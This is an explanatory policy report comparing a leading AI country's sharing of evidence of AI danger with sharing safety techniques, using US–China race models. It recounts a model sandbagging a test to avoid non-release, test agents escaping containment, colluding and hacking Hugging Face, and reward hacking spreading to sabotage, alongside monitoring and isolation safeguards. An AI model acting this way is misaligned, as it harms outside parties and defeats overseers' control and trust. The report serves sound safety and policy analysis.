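# Sharing Evidence of AI Dangers with a Rival, Compared with Sharing Safety Techniques

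## What counts as evidence of danger, and what counts as a safety technique?

Countries that compete in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide what to tell each other about its dangers. The leading country tends to encounter a danger first, because its companies build the most capable systems, and it often finds the first ways to reduce that danger too. It can share both the evidence of danger and the safety techniques, share neither, or share only the evidence. The main case today is the United States and China. The longest record comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons.

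The leader is the state whose developers are ahead, and the rival is the competing state behind it. Broadly, the rival can either race, which means developing as fast as it can, or take care, which means accepting delay to reduce risk. Information from the leader could push the rival either way, depending on exactly what the leader shares.

Evidence of danger is information that an AI system is or may be harmful. A safety technique is a method that makes an AI system less likely to cause harm, such as a training method, a monitor or a safeguard. The simplest way to tell them apart is that evidence changes what the rival believes, while a technique changes what it can do. A government that learns of a model deceiving its testers has a new reason to worry but no new way to prevent the deception. If it receives a method that works against such deception, it can use a stronger model than it would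 otherwise have risked using, possibly for military purposes. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argues that trust in AI systems, more than their ability, will soon limit what armed forces and intelligence services can do with them.

### Three kinds of evidence

A misalignment finding is a test result or observation that shows a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer for policymakers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an example from research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. A model taking a chemistry test read in a note that its developers would not release it if it scored too well, and it reasoned that it should get some of the answers wrong on purpose. CSIS stresses that many of the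 most worrying findings come from situations researchers staged, so a sceptical reader can reply that models would not behave this way in ordinary use.

An incident report describes harm, or a near miss, that an AI system caused outside a planned test. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. The models were taking a test at the time, but Hugging Face had no part in it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the breach in its public monitor of such events as *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*. According to the entry's AI-generated explanation, the breach counts as an incident and not just a hazard because the harm had actually happened. That makes it harder to dismiss for readers who discount staged experiments.

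A dangerous-capability result is a measurement showing that a model can do something harmful, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. For example, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found their hacking ability similar to that of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Capability is separate from misalignment, since a very capable model may do exactly what its operators ask, and a misaligned one may be too weak to do much damage.

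One safety technique is OpenAI's monitoring of its models' chain of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes out as it works. An automated system reads those steps and the model's actions, and alerts staff when it finds signs of cheating, deception or an attempt to get around security controls.

Sharing evidence can harm the leader in two ways. Attention hazard is the risk that a warning shows the recipient a capability worth acquiring. A government that reads about AI models breaking into a company's servers without human direction may decide it wants such models. This risk is greatest for dangerous-capability results and probably small for most misalignment findings, since few governments want a model that deceives its own operators. Intelligence cost is what a disclosure lets the recipient infer about the sender's capabilities, methods, weaknesses or sources. A test score reveals roughly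 how strong the sender's model is, and a detailed misalignment finding reveals where the sender's systems fail. Sharing techniques also has an intelligence cost, because a safeguard reveals something about the system it protects.

### Where the distinction blurs

Test methods fall on both sides of the line. ExploitGym, the test in use when the Hugging Face incident happened, is a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. A score on it is a dangerous-capability result. But OpenAI runs such tests in order to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, and a developer without a good test can't tell how strong its safeguards have to be. So a leader that passes on the score changes the rival's beliefs, while a leader that passes on the test gives the rival something to build with. (ExploitGym's developers have published both a paper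 and code, so in this instance there was little to hold back.)

The chain-of-thought monitor can likewise both produce evidence and serve as a safeguard. After the incident, OpenAI ran it over the records of old training runs and found evidence of how the misbehaviour had developed. The company now requires such monitoring as a safeguard whenever models of a certain strength use software tools in reinforcement learning or tests.

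A precise description of a failure can also suggest how to fix it. CNAS gives an example. Models sometimes learn in training to collect a reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, and some of those models then engage in sabotage and deception in unrelated settings. The proposed explanation is that the model learns to treat its own cheating as wrongdoing and generalises to other kinds of misbehaviour. This explanation suggests telling the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. When researchers did so, the cheating no longer led to wider misbehaviour. A leader that shared the full finding would therefore reveal nearly all of the technique, even if it meant to withhold it.

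Sharing a fix sometimes reveals the danger it addresses. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

As a rough test, a passage describes a safety technique if an engineer could build or change something after reading it, and it is evidence of danger if it only gives the engineer reason for concern. Most documents contain both.

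### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold, and a research model it never meant to release. It ran them as agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task with software tools. It had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in an environment cut off from the open internet, but the agents found ways to communicate and get out. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Nobody had told them to do this, and they did it while trying to pass the test.

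METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises for the investigation.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the alert to the attack the next day, and the company told the public on 21 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August and a shorter account the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which it called the event a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

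### Sorting OpenAI's report

Suppose the technical report had been confidential and an American official had to decide which parts to send to Beijing. Its contents can be divided into the fact that the event happened, the capabilities it revealed, its causes and the remedies.

Models under test got out of a sealed environment and attacked an outside company, and their developer raised the alarm eight days after the break-in began. That account is only evidence of danger, because it contains no technical detail that anyone could use to build something. It would still give a Chinese laboratory that runs similar tests good reason to check its own sealed environments.

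The agents' capabilities are also evidence of danger, in effect an unplanned dangerous-capability result. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. The agents found and combined previously unknown flaws. In under 13 hours they went from running code on a single part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. OpenAI concluded that defenders should stop assuming that a sophisticated cyber operation needs continuous human direction. This part of the report creates the attention hazard. OpenAI expects attackers to refine such groups of agents and use them on purpose, and a military planner could read the report as a recommendation to do so.

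The causes are harder to classify. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that cheating had become more common over the training runs that produced the research model. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and they were more likely to stray the longer they worked. They also adopted one another's goals. In one exchange that OpenAI reproduces, an agent paused because the attack was outside its task, then went ahead after another agent sent it a "GO".

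All of this explains why models pursued aims their developers had not intended, so by definition it belongs with the misalignment findings. Yet it fails the engineer test. Someone at a rival laboratory who read that unsolvable tasks had driven the agents to cheat could start removing such tasks the same afternoon. In OpenAI's two accounts, nearly every cause has a remedy to match:

| Cause OpenAI identified | Remedy OpenAI planned or introduced |
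|---|---|
| Training rewarded agents that cheated | Graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did |
| Agents persisted with tasks that seemed impossible | Rewards for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely |
| Agents adopted goals from other agents | Training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these tests | Mandatory monitoring of tool-using training and tests for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above |
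| Staff noticed early signs but did not escalate them far enough | Clearer rules on who must respond, and a pause if responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |

The agents' motive for attacking Hugging Face is less settled than the fact that they did it. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that went looking for solutions to their tasks. METR's investigators thought the agents attacked mainly to work out how the automatic scorer operated, and much less to steal answers. OpenAI's shorter account mentions both motives. The difference matters because keeping the answers out of reach does little to stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer. A leader can therefore warn a rival about a real danger but give the wrong explanation for it.

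The remedies, which take up about seven of the report's 38 pages, are safety techniques by definition, though much of what OpenAI published is closer to a statement of intent. For instance, the company plans to use alignment reward models, which score a model's conduct during training, in more of its work. It does not supply those models, the data behind them, or the thresholds at which it would interrupt a training run, so a rival learns which direction to take but has to do the work itself. The organisational measures are easier to copy. A competent laboratory could adopt the 30-minute rule, or the use of two independent layers of network isolation for risky tests, from the report's description alone.

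In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. This result is evidence about a technique, so it doesn't fit well under either heading. A rival who sees it learns that a fairly low-effort measure works, but doesn't get the measure itself.

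### Who leads, and by how much

At the end of 2026, the United States leads China in AI by a matter of months. Most comparisons rely on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the best of these are Chinese, while the best models overall are American and closed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on one general index in October. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each major open-weight model with the first public closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December, the strongest open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October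 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 performed as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Whether the gap is closing depends on the measure. AISI estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to ten months through most of 2025, and later at four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. All these figures compare released models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the main model involved in the Hugging Face incident was private. Chinese companies may also be holding models back, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the gap between released models.

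Even so, the public figures roughly indicate how long a warning stays useful. If models that anyone can download remain six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, they will match the best public American hacking models of July 2026 around the start of 2027. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Chinese laboratories can therefore treat news of what American models can do today as a forecast, and most of its value depends on getting it early.

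### Published and unpublished evidence

Much evidence of danger reaches the rival without any government deciding to send it. OpenAI published its report online and METR published its findings there too, so an official in Beijing could read both on the same day as an official in Washington. The leader has to decide only whether to share the rest, which consists of internal incidents, redacted findings and classified tests.

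An AI company's internal incidents can stay unknown to outsiders for a long time. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw an agent communicating through an unapproved channel and agents reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant, and the sighting appeared in the company's report in late August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the weeks after the breach that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. In cases like these, the company knows before the government does, and the government can share only the evidence it knows about.

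Publication also takes time. Three days after OpenAI's first announcement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that people in the industry were still asking what had happened, and that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. The full report came five weeks after the announcement. A rival running similar tests that summer would have found the same facts more useful in July.

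Evidence of danger is sometimes published with details redacted. The terms of METR's investigation let OpenAI redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated that, apart from the redactions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

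Classified tests are the least visible of the three. A government that tests what a model knows about nuclear weapons, for example, would ordinarily classify both the questions and the results, and even the existence of a worrying answer may be secret. The leader has no published version to point to, and by default it shares nothing.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct line for reporting AI incidents (the "incident channel"). The channel would be useful mainly in the weeks before an incident is published, and for incidents that no company intends to publish, because it adds little once an event is in the newspapers.

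## How does each kind of sharing change a rival's incentive to race?

A warning is useful to the leader only if it changes what the rival does. A government that learns that AI models can escape their test environments may tell its laboratories to slow down, ignore the news, or decide that it needs such models sooner. A safety technique instead changes how dangerous it is to hurry or how much a developer loses by going slowly. A small model with arbitrary numbers helps separate these effects.

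### A small model of the rival's choice

Suppose the rival has a 0.5 chance of winning if it races and a 0.3 chance if it takes care. Winning adds 100 to its payoff, losing adds nothing, and a disaster subtracts 300. The rival doesn't know whether racing is dangerous, and assigns probability *p* to the possibility that it is. If racing is dangerous, the probability of disaster is 0.4 if the rival races and 0.1 if it takes care. If it isn't, there is no disaster either way.

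Racing adds (0.5 − 0.3) × 100 = 20 to the rival's expected winnings. It also adds *p* × (0.4 − 0.1) × 300 = 90*p* to the expected cost of disaster. So the rival races if 20 > 90*p*, which means *p* is below about 0.22.

Now suppose that haste really is dangerous, but that the rival starts out thinking this unlikely, with *p* at 0.1. The outcome depends on what the leader shares:

| What the leader shares | Rival's *p* | Rival races if *p* is below | Choice | Rival's chance of winning | True risk of disaster |
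|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.22 | Races | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Evidence of danger | 0.4 | 0.22 | Takes care | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A technique that halves the risk of racing | 0.1 (0.4 with evidence) | 0.67 | Races | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A technique that makes care cheaper | 0.1 | 0.06 | Takes care | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Evidence that also doubles the prize in the rival's eyes | 0.4 | 0.44 | Races | 0.5 | 0.4 |

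If the leader shares nothing, the rival expects to lose 9 from extra disasters and gain 20 by racing, so it races. Evidence that raises *p* to 0.4 raises the expected loss to 36, so the rival takes care. Changing the rival's behaviour takes fairly strong evidence. To raise *p* from 0.1 to the threshold of about 0.22, the evidence must be about 2.6 times as likely in a world where haste is dangerous as in one where it is safe. Weaker evidence shifts the rival's opinion slightly, but it still races. Raising *p* to 0.4 takes a ratio of six.

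A technique that halves the risk from racing, from 0.4 to 0.2, cuts the extra expected loss from racing to 30*p*. The rival now races unless *p* is above 0.67, so it races whether or not it has also seen the evidence. The true risk is then 0.2, which is lower than the 0.4 from sharing nothing but higher than the 0.1 from sharing the evidence alone.

Suppose instead that the technique lets a careful developer move faster, for example by automating safety tests that used to take months. A careful rival now wins with probability 0.45, so racing adds only 5 to its expected winnings. The threshold drops to 0.06, and the rival takes care even without a warning.

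The last row of the table shows the attention hazard. The rival believes the warning but also decides that winning is worth 200. It then gains 40 from racing and loses 36, so it narrowly prefers to race. It would have taken care if the warning had raised *p* to 0.5. The leader could also have prevented the problem by sending the technique that makes care easier along with the evidence, because the rival would then gain only 10 from racing, even with the doubled prize.

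### Safer haste and cheaper care

A safety technique gives the rival more reason to race if it makes rushing less dangerous, and less reason if it reduces the time and effort that caution takes. An outer layer of network isolation mostly makes rushing less dangerous, because it lets a laboratory run a model it doesn't trust. A test that clears a safe model in a day instead of a month makes caution less time-consuming. Many techniques do some of both. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning could let a laboratory use a riskier model, or it could save weeks of manual checking.

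The effect also depends on how much safer the technique makes racing. Suppose a rival has seen the evidence, so that *p* is 0.4, and successive techniques make racing steadily safer. The rival keeps taking care, and the true risk stays at 0.1, until the risk of racing falls to about 0.27. Just below that point the rival switches to racing, and the true risk jumps to about 0.27. Further improvements lower the risk, but it returns to 0.1 only when racing is as safe as care was. Making care safer at the same time doesn't necessarily help. If the technique halves the risks of racing and care, to 0.2 and 0.05, the threshold for *p* is 0.44, so the warned rival still races. An unwarned rival would have raced anyway, so every improvement reduces the risk from it.

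Sharing only evidence gives the leader the best result in the table, with a risk of disaster tied for the lowest and the lowest chance that the rival wins. This is the simplest argument for sharing evidence of danger while withholding safety techniques. It is also a reason for the rival to doubt the warning, since the leader would benefit from slowing the rival down even if the danger were imaginary.

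The model treats the rival as one person who knows all the numbers except *p* and chooses once. It leaves out other uses of a safety technique, such as making a weapon more reliable. It also includes only the rival's losses in a disaster, although the leader would probably suffer too.

Most importantly, the leader in this model does nothing after sharing. Suppose instead that the leader also races and that, if haste is dangerous, it has a 0.5 chance of causing the same disaster by itself. The rival's care then makes a difference only in the half of cases where the leader has not already caused the disaster. The extra loss from racing falls from 90*p* to 45*p*, the threshold rises to 0.44, and a rival with *p* at 0.4 races. A leader that keeps racing after sending a warning therefore weakens the warning's effect, even on a rival who fully believes it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which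 disputes the view that racing serves a country's own interest, likewise argues that one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race.

### What published race models assume and find

Economists and political scientists have built models in which both rivals choose how to act. Nearly all of these models assume that every player already knows how dangerous the technology is, so they are more useful for studying the effects of sharing safety techniques, or of learning who is ahead, than the effects of sharing evidence of danger.

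Much of this work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

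In the simplest version, none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*, the safety level times the enmity. But it also accepts a little more risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), and if that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing its choice alone. More enmity or more teams increase the danger, while a larger μ reduces it because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

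Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss sharing techniques, but their formulas apply to techniques that reduce the performance a team gives up for each unit of safety. Halving that loss has the same effect as doubling μ. For two teams with the highest enmity that know each other's capability, raising μ from 1 to 2 cuts the probability of disaster from 67% to 42%, which is still high.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that move through three levels of knowledge. At each step, a state can use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. A state at the third level can use the technology without risk. The model assumes that a disaster is worse for both sides than losing the race.

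They find that making the most powerful version safer can make the whole race more dangerous, because people take more risks when each risk is smaller, an effect they call risk compensation. In one example, enmity is fairly low, one state leads, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. If the most powerful version's risk per use is above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait, and use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If that risk falls below about 17%, both states use the most powerful version they have at every stage. With the paper's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster works out at about 4% in the cautious equilibrium, but about 17% once safety research has cut the risk per use to 16%.

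The size of this effect depends on enmity. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using their most dangerous systems already, in which case a safety improvement simply makes those systems safer. Stafford and colleagues conclude that safety insights are more likely to reduce total risk when enmity is high. This partly contradicts the intuition that only friends should share safety research.

Two recent models address when competitors would slow down without an enforcer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible. Of racing and restraint, only racing can last if the danger is low, and only restraint if it is high. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects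 of the other. The two economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

If evidence of danger raises both sides' estimate of the risk, then in this model it could move them from the range where only racing is stable into one where restraint is possible. Faster safety progress also favours restraint, but racing would still be possible even if safety research moved almost as fast as development.

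In the pattern of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe, only the leader pauses. The firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, which a leader hoping to slow its rival might not expect. This follows from the assumption that danger depends entirely on the most advanced system in the world, so a follower can hurry without adding to the danger. That assumption may suit an AI that escapes human control at some unknown level of ability, but it fits the Hugging Face breach less well, since a laboratory six months behind could cause a similar accident by carelessly running the same kind of test.

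Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models a race in which a firm that stops can't start again. When risk is high relative to the profit from going further, each firm in the model wants to stop only if the other stops too. If each has little trust that the other is rational, both race until disaster strikes. Evidence of danger can therefore persuade a rival that stopping together would be best, but the rival may still have no assurance that the leader will stop.

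*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. Each state's choice depends mainly on how bad it thinks a loss of control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. If both think it bad enough, pausing is in each state's own interest. If neither does, they race. There is also a range in which each would pause if it could count on the other to do the same.

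In the remaining outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leader is worried enough to pause, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. This gives the leader a clear reason to share its evidence. Its caution achieves little while the laggard thinks the danger is small, and the laggard may think so only because it hasn't seen that evidence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), however, models a race to artificial general intelligence in which the players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. Coming second is so bad for a player that waiting has no value, and because the catastrophe would hit everyone, its size doesn't deter anyone from racing. If that is right, evidence of danger has no effect on a rival's pace. The small model above gives a similar result when the rival is sure that the leader will cause the catastrophe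 anyway, since the rival's own caution would then make no difference. The result is therefore most plausible for a rival that expects the leader to keep racing, and less plausible for one that thinks its own conduct matters.

### Learning who is ahead

A rival can often learn something about its position in the race from evidence of danger, most directly from a dangerous-capability result, which measures capability. Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge can itself be harmful. For two teams with the highest enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. With low enmity and a small μ, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own, though knowing neither is still safest.

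Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the race. In their version, the better performer is only more likely to win, and a quantity called decisiveness sets how much more likely. They found that revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but makes them cut safety drastically if they turn out to be close. The second effect dominates only when a small lead nearly settles the race. In their main simulation, the threshold is a decisiveness of 6, at which a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. Below that threshold, it is safer for both sides to know each other's capabilities.

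Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing itself far behind, hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The researchers suggest that an honest and credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed Washington that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme that he had allowed to drift. These examples show that the mechanism is plausible, but a few chosen cases can't establish how often it operates.

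In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, Stafford and colleagues find that a race with a gap can be more dangerous than a close one when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable. A state that is level with its rival can wait until it understands the technology better, while one that is somewhat behind may see a gamble as its only chance. A state that is very far behind gives up. The result differs from that of Emery-Xu and colleagues largely because of timing. Players in their model choose only once, so a close race gives them strong reason to sacrifice safety immediately, whereas players who can wait have something to lose by rushing.

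In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind, which supports the idea that laggards act out of desperation. Compared with safe choices, unsafe ones brought a larger immediate reward and moved a player forward faster, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The setback affected only that player, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when unsafe development endangers everyone.

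China resembles the capable laggard in these models more than the hopeless one, since its best released AI systems are only months behind. Learning that the gap is somewhat larger than it thought might therefore increase its incentive to race the most. Test scores for systems already on sale reveal little about the gap, because Chinese laboratories can run the same tests on them. A result from an unreleased system reveals much more, as does an incident report that describes what such a system did. A misalignment finding usually reveals less about who is ahead.

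Secrecy about capabilities can also encourage racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version of its model in which each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its competitor responds, which makes it more tempting to break a tacit agreement to go slowly. Knowing the other side's position does harm in models where each side decides once, but can help in models where each can respond to the other's moves. The second type fits Washington and Beijing better because they keep making new decisions, but neither has yet agreed to slow down, so there is little restraint for openness to protect.

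### Whether better brakes lead to faster driving

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) makes the practical case against sharing techniques, arguing that "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously." Because armed forces use AI more widely once they trust it, sharing techniques could make China a stronger competitor. China might also deploy slightly safer but still unreliable systems where a failure could start a crisis or cause an accident that spreads beyond its borders. American officials once had a similar worry about giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons.

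Techniques can also improve the rival's AI directly. RAND gives three examples. Training a model on human ratings of its answers can teach it the raters' values. A test of hacking ability can be used to train a model to hack. And research into how models work internally, meant to help people check that they are safe, has sometimes suggested more efficient designs. For these reasons RAND prefers to engage China on less technical matters such as risk management and incident reporting, though it accepts that some of these could also encourage faster AI development.

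In the small model, sharing the technique cuts the risk from 0.4 to 0.2 if the rival is unwarned and would race anyway. If the rival has been warned and would not race without the technique, sharing raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.2, which is RAND's worry. Suppose the leader doesn't know which rival it faces, and gives probability *q* to the rival racing without the technique. The expected risk is then 0.1 + 0.3*q* without sharing and 0.2 with it, so sharing is better if *q* is above one third. That threshold depends on the model's arbitrary numbers and ignores any advantage the technique gives the rival in the race, but sharing can make sense even if the leader isn't certain that its rival will race.

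High enmity strengthens the reply, because a bitter rival is more likely to be racing already. But it also makes the leader more reluctant to help that rival win. So the leader is often least willing to share anything when a shared technique is most likely to prevent an accident.

RAND grants that Chinese laboratories would probably discover most of the techniques on their own, but thinks that a lead of even a few months could be valuable, especially if AI progress speeds up. This is a stronger reason to withhold techniques that confer an advantage than those that mainly prevent accidents, because the accidents they would have prevented could happen during those months.

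### Warnings without remedies

One objection to sharing only the evidence is that a warning is useless to someone who can't act on it. If the leader tells China that models may deceive their testers but withholds every method for preventing this, a Chinese laboratory may not know what to do next.

The small model assumes that slowing down is enough to reduce the risk much, and the objection is correct when that assumption is false. Suppose that slowing down reduced the probability of disaster only from 0.4 to 0.35. Racing would then add at most 15 to the rival's expected losses, even if the rival was certain that the danger was real, so it would still race to gain the extra 20. A rival that thinks the danger has a 0.4 probability of being real (*p* = 0.4) slows down only if doing so brings the probability of disaster below about 0.23.

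Ordinary caution probably achieves this for some dangers. A laboratory that hears about an escape from a test environment can check its network connections, give its agents less access and postpone the riskiest tests, all without any secret technique. Undetected deception is harder to guard against. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, an extra month of the same testing may find nothing, and a rival without better methods would lose time and gain little safety. The objection therefore applies more strongly to many misalignment findings than to incident reports.

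Even then, a warning can help direct the rival's own research. A laboratory that knows which failure to look for is likely to find a remedy sooner, especially if the warning explains the cause. Chinese researchers are well able to do this research. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls them "incredibly inventive" and thinks that future breakthroughs in safety may just as well come from China. This answers the objection only where there is enough time. A warning about a danger two years away leaves time for research, but a rival that already has the dangerous model may need to be given the remedy.

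A country determined to race has little use for any warning, because it has already decided against delay. It might still use a safety technique that requires no sacrifice, and techniques that make racing safer do the most good with such a country. Evidence of danger works best on a rival that hasn't decided whether to race.

### Techniques that add much safety and little capability

Sheehan suggests choosing which techniques to share by comparing how much they improve safety with how much they improve capability. If a measure would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Sheehan would apply this test to methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Where technical exchange is too risky, the two countries could discuss their broad approach to testing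 instead.

A proposal from commentators at the Brookings Institution, another Washington research organisation, goes further. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls for government experts from both countries to exchange risk assessments and mitigation techniques regularly. Its initial list of risks covers cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems in critical infrastructure. The techniques include ways to test models before release, align them with their users' intentions and keep them inside safe environments.

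The 25-to-2 test deals well with the danger that a technique will improve the rival's models, but it doesn't account for risk compensation. A monitor that halved the risk of racing and added no capability would pass easily, yet in the small model it would lead a warned rival to start racing. The leader also has to ask whether the rival would use a system that it would otherwise have held back. Stafford and colleagues conclude from their version of this problem that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to reduce the risk substantially. In other cases, they suggest, researchers might do more good by making a less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states choose it over the more dangerous one.

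Such exchanges may also affect what each side believes about the other. Sheehan argues that if each country's leaders know nothing about the other country's safeguards, they will assume it is racing recklessly. A rival that believes this about the leading country has less reason to slow down, since the leading country's haste may cause the disaster anyway. The leading country could weaken that belief by describing both the danger and what it does about it, without sharing the methods themselves.

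Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep bargaining out of these exchanges. Sheehan thinks safety work done as a grudging concession would not succeed, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect each country to adopt what it finds useful for its own reasons. But bargains may have a role, according to a formal model in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022). In the model, the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards of leading are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

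Evidence of danger could reduce what the leader must offer in such a bargain. In the small model, an unwarned rival expects to gain 11 more from racing than from care, so the leader would have to offer it something worth at least 11 to slow down. Evidence that raised *p* only from 0.1 to 0.2 would not change the rival's choice by itself, but it would reduce the minimum offer from 11 to 2.

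## Why would a rival believe a warning from its competitor?

A rival has reason to suspect that a leader's warning is exaggerated, because the leader gains when the rival slows down. The political scientist James Fearon described the general problem in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). States have private information about their own strength and resolve, and they have a reason to misrepresent it. Fearon argued that this helps explain why countries sometimes fight even though a settlement would have left both better off. In AI, the same distrust could lead a rival to ignore a true warning.

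### How a possible bluff weakens a warning

Suppose again that the rival gives the danger a probability of 0.1, and that the leader always sends a warning when the danger is real. If the danger isn't real, the leader sends a false warning with probability *f*. The chance of a true warning is 0.1 and the chance of a false one is 0.9*f*, so by Bayes' rule, after a warning the rival's probability that the danger is real is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9*f*).

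| Chance that the leader would warn falsely (*f*) | Rival's belief after a warning | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | Races |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | Races |
| 0.39 | 0.22 | On the threshold |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | Takes care |
| One in six | 0.40 | Takes care |
| 0 | 1 | Takes care |

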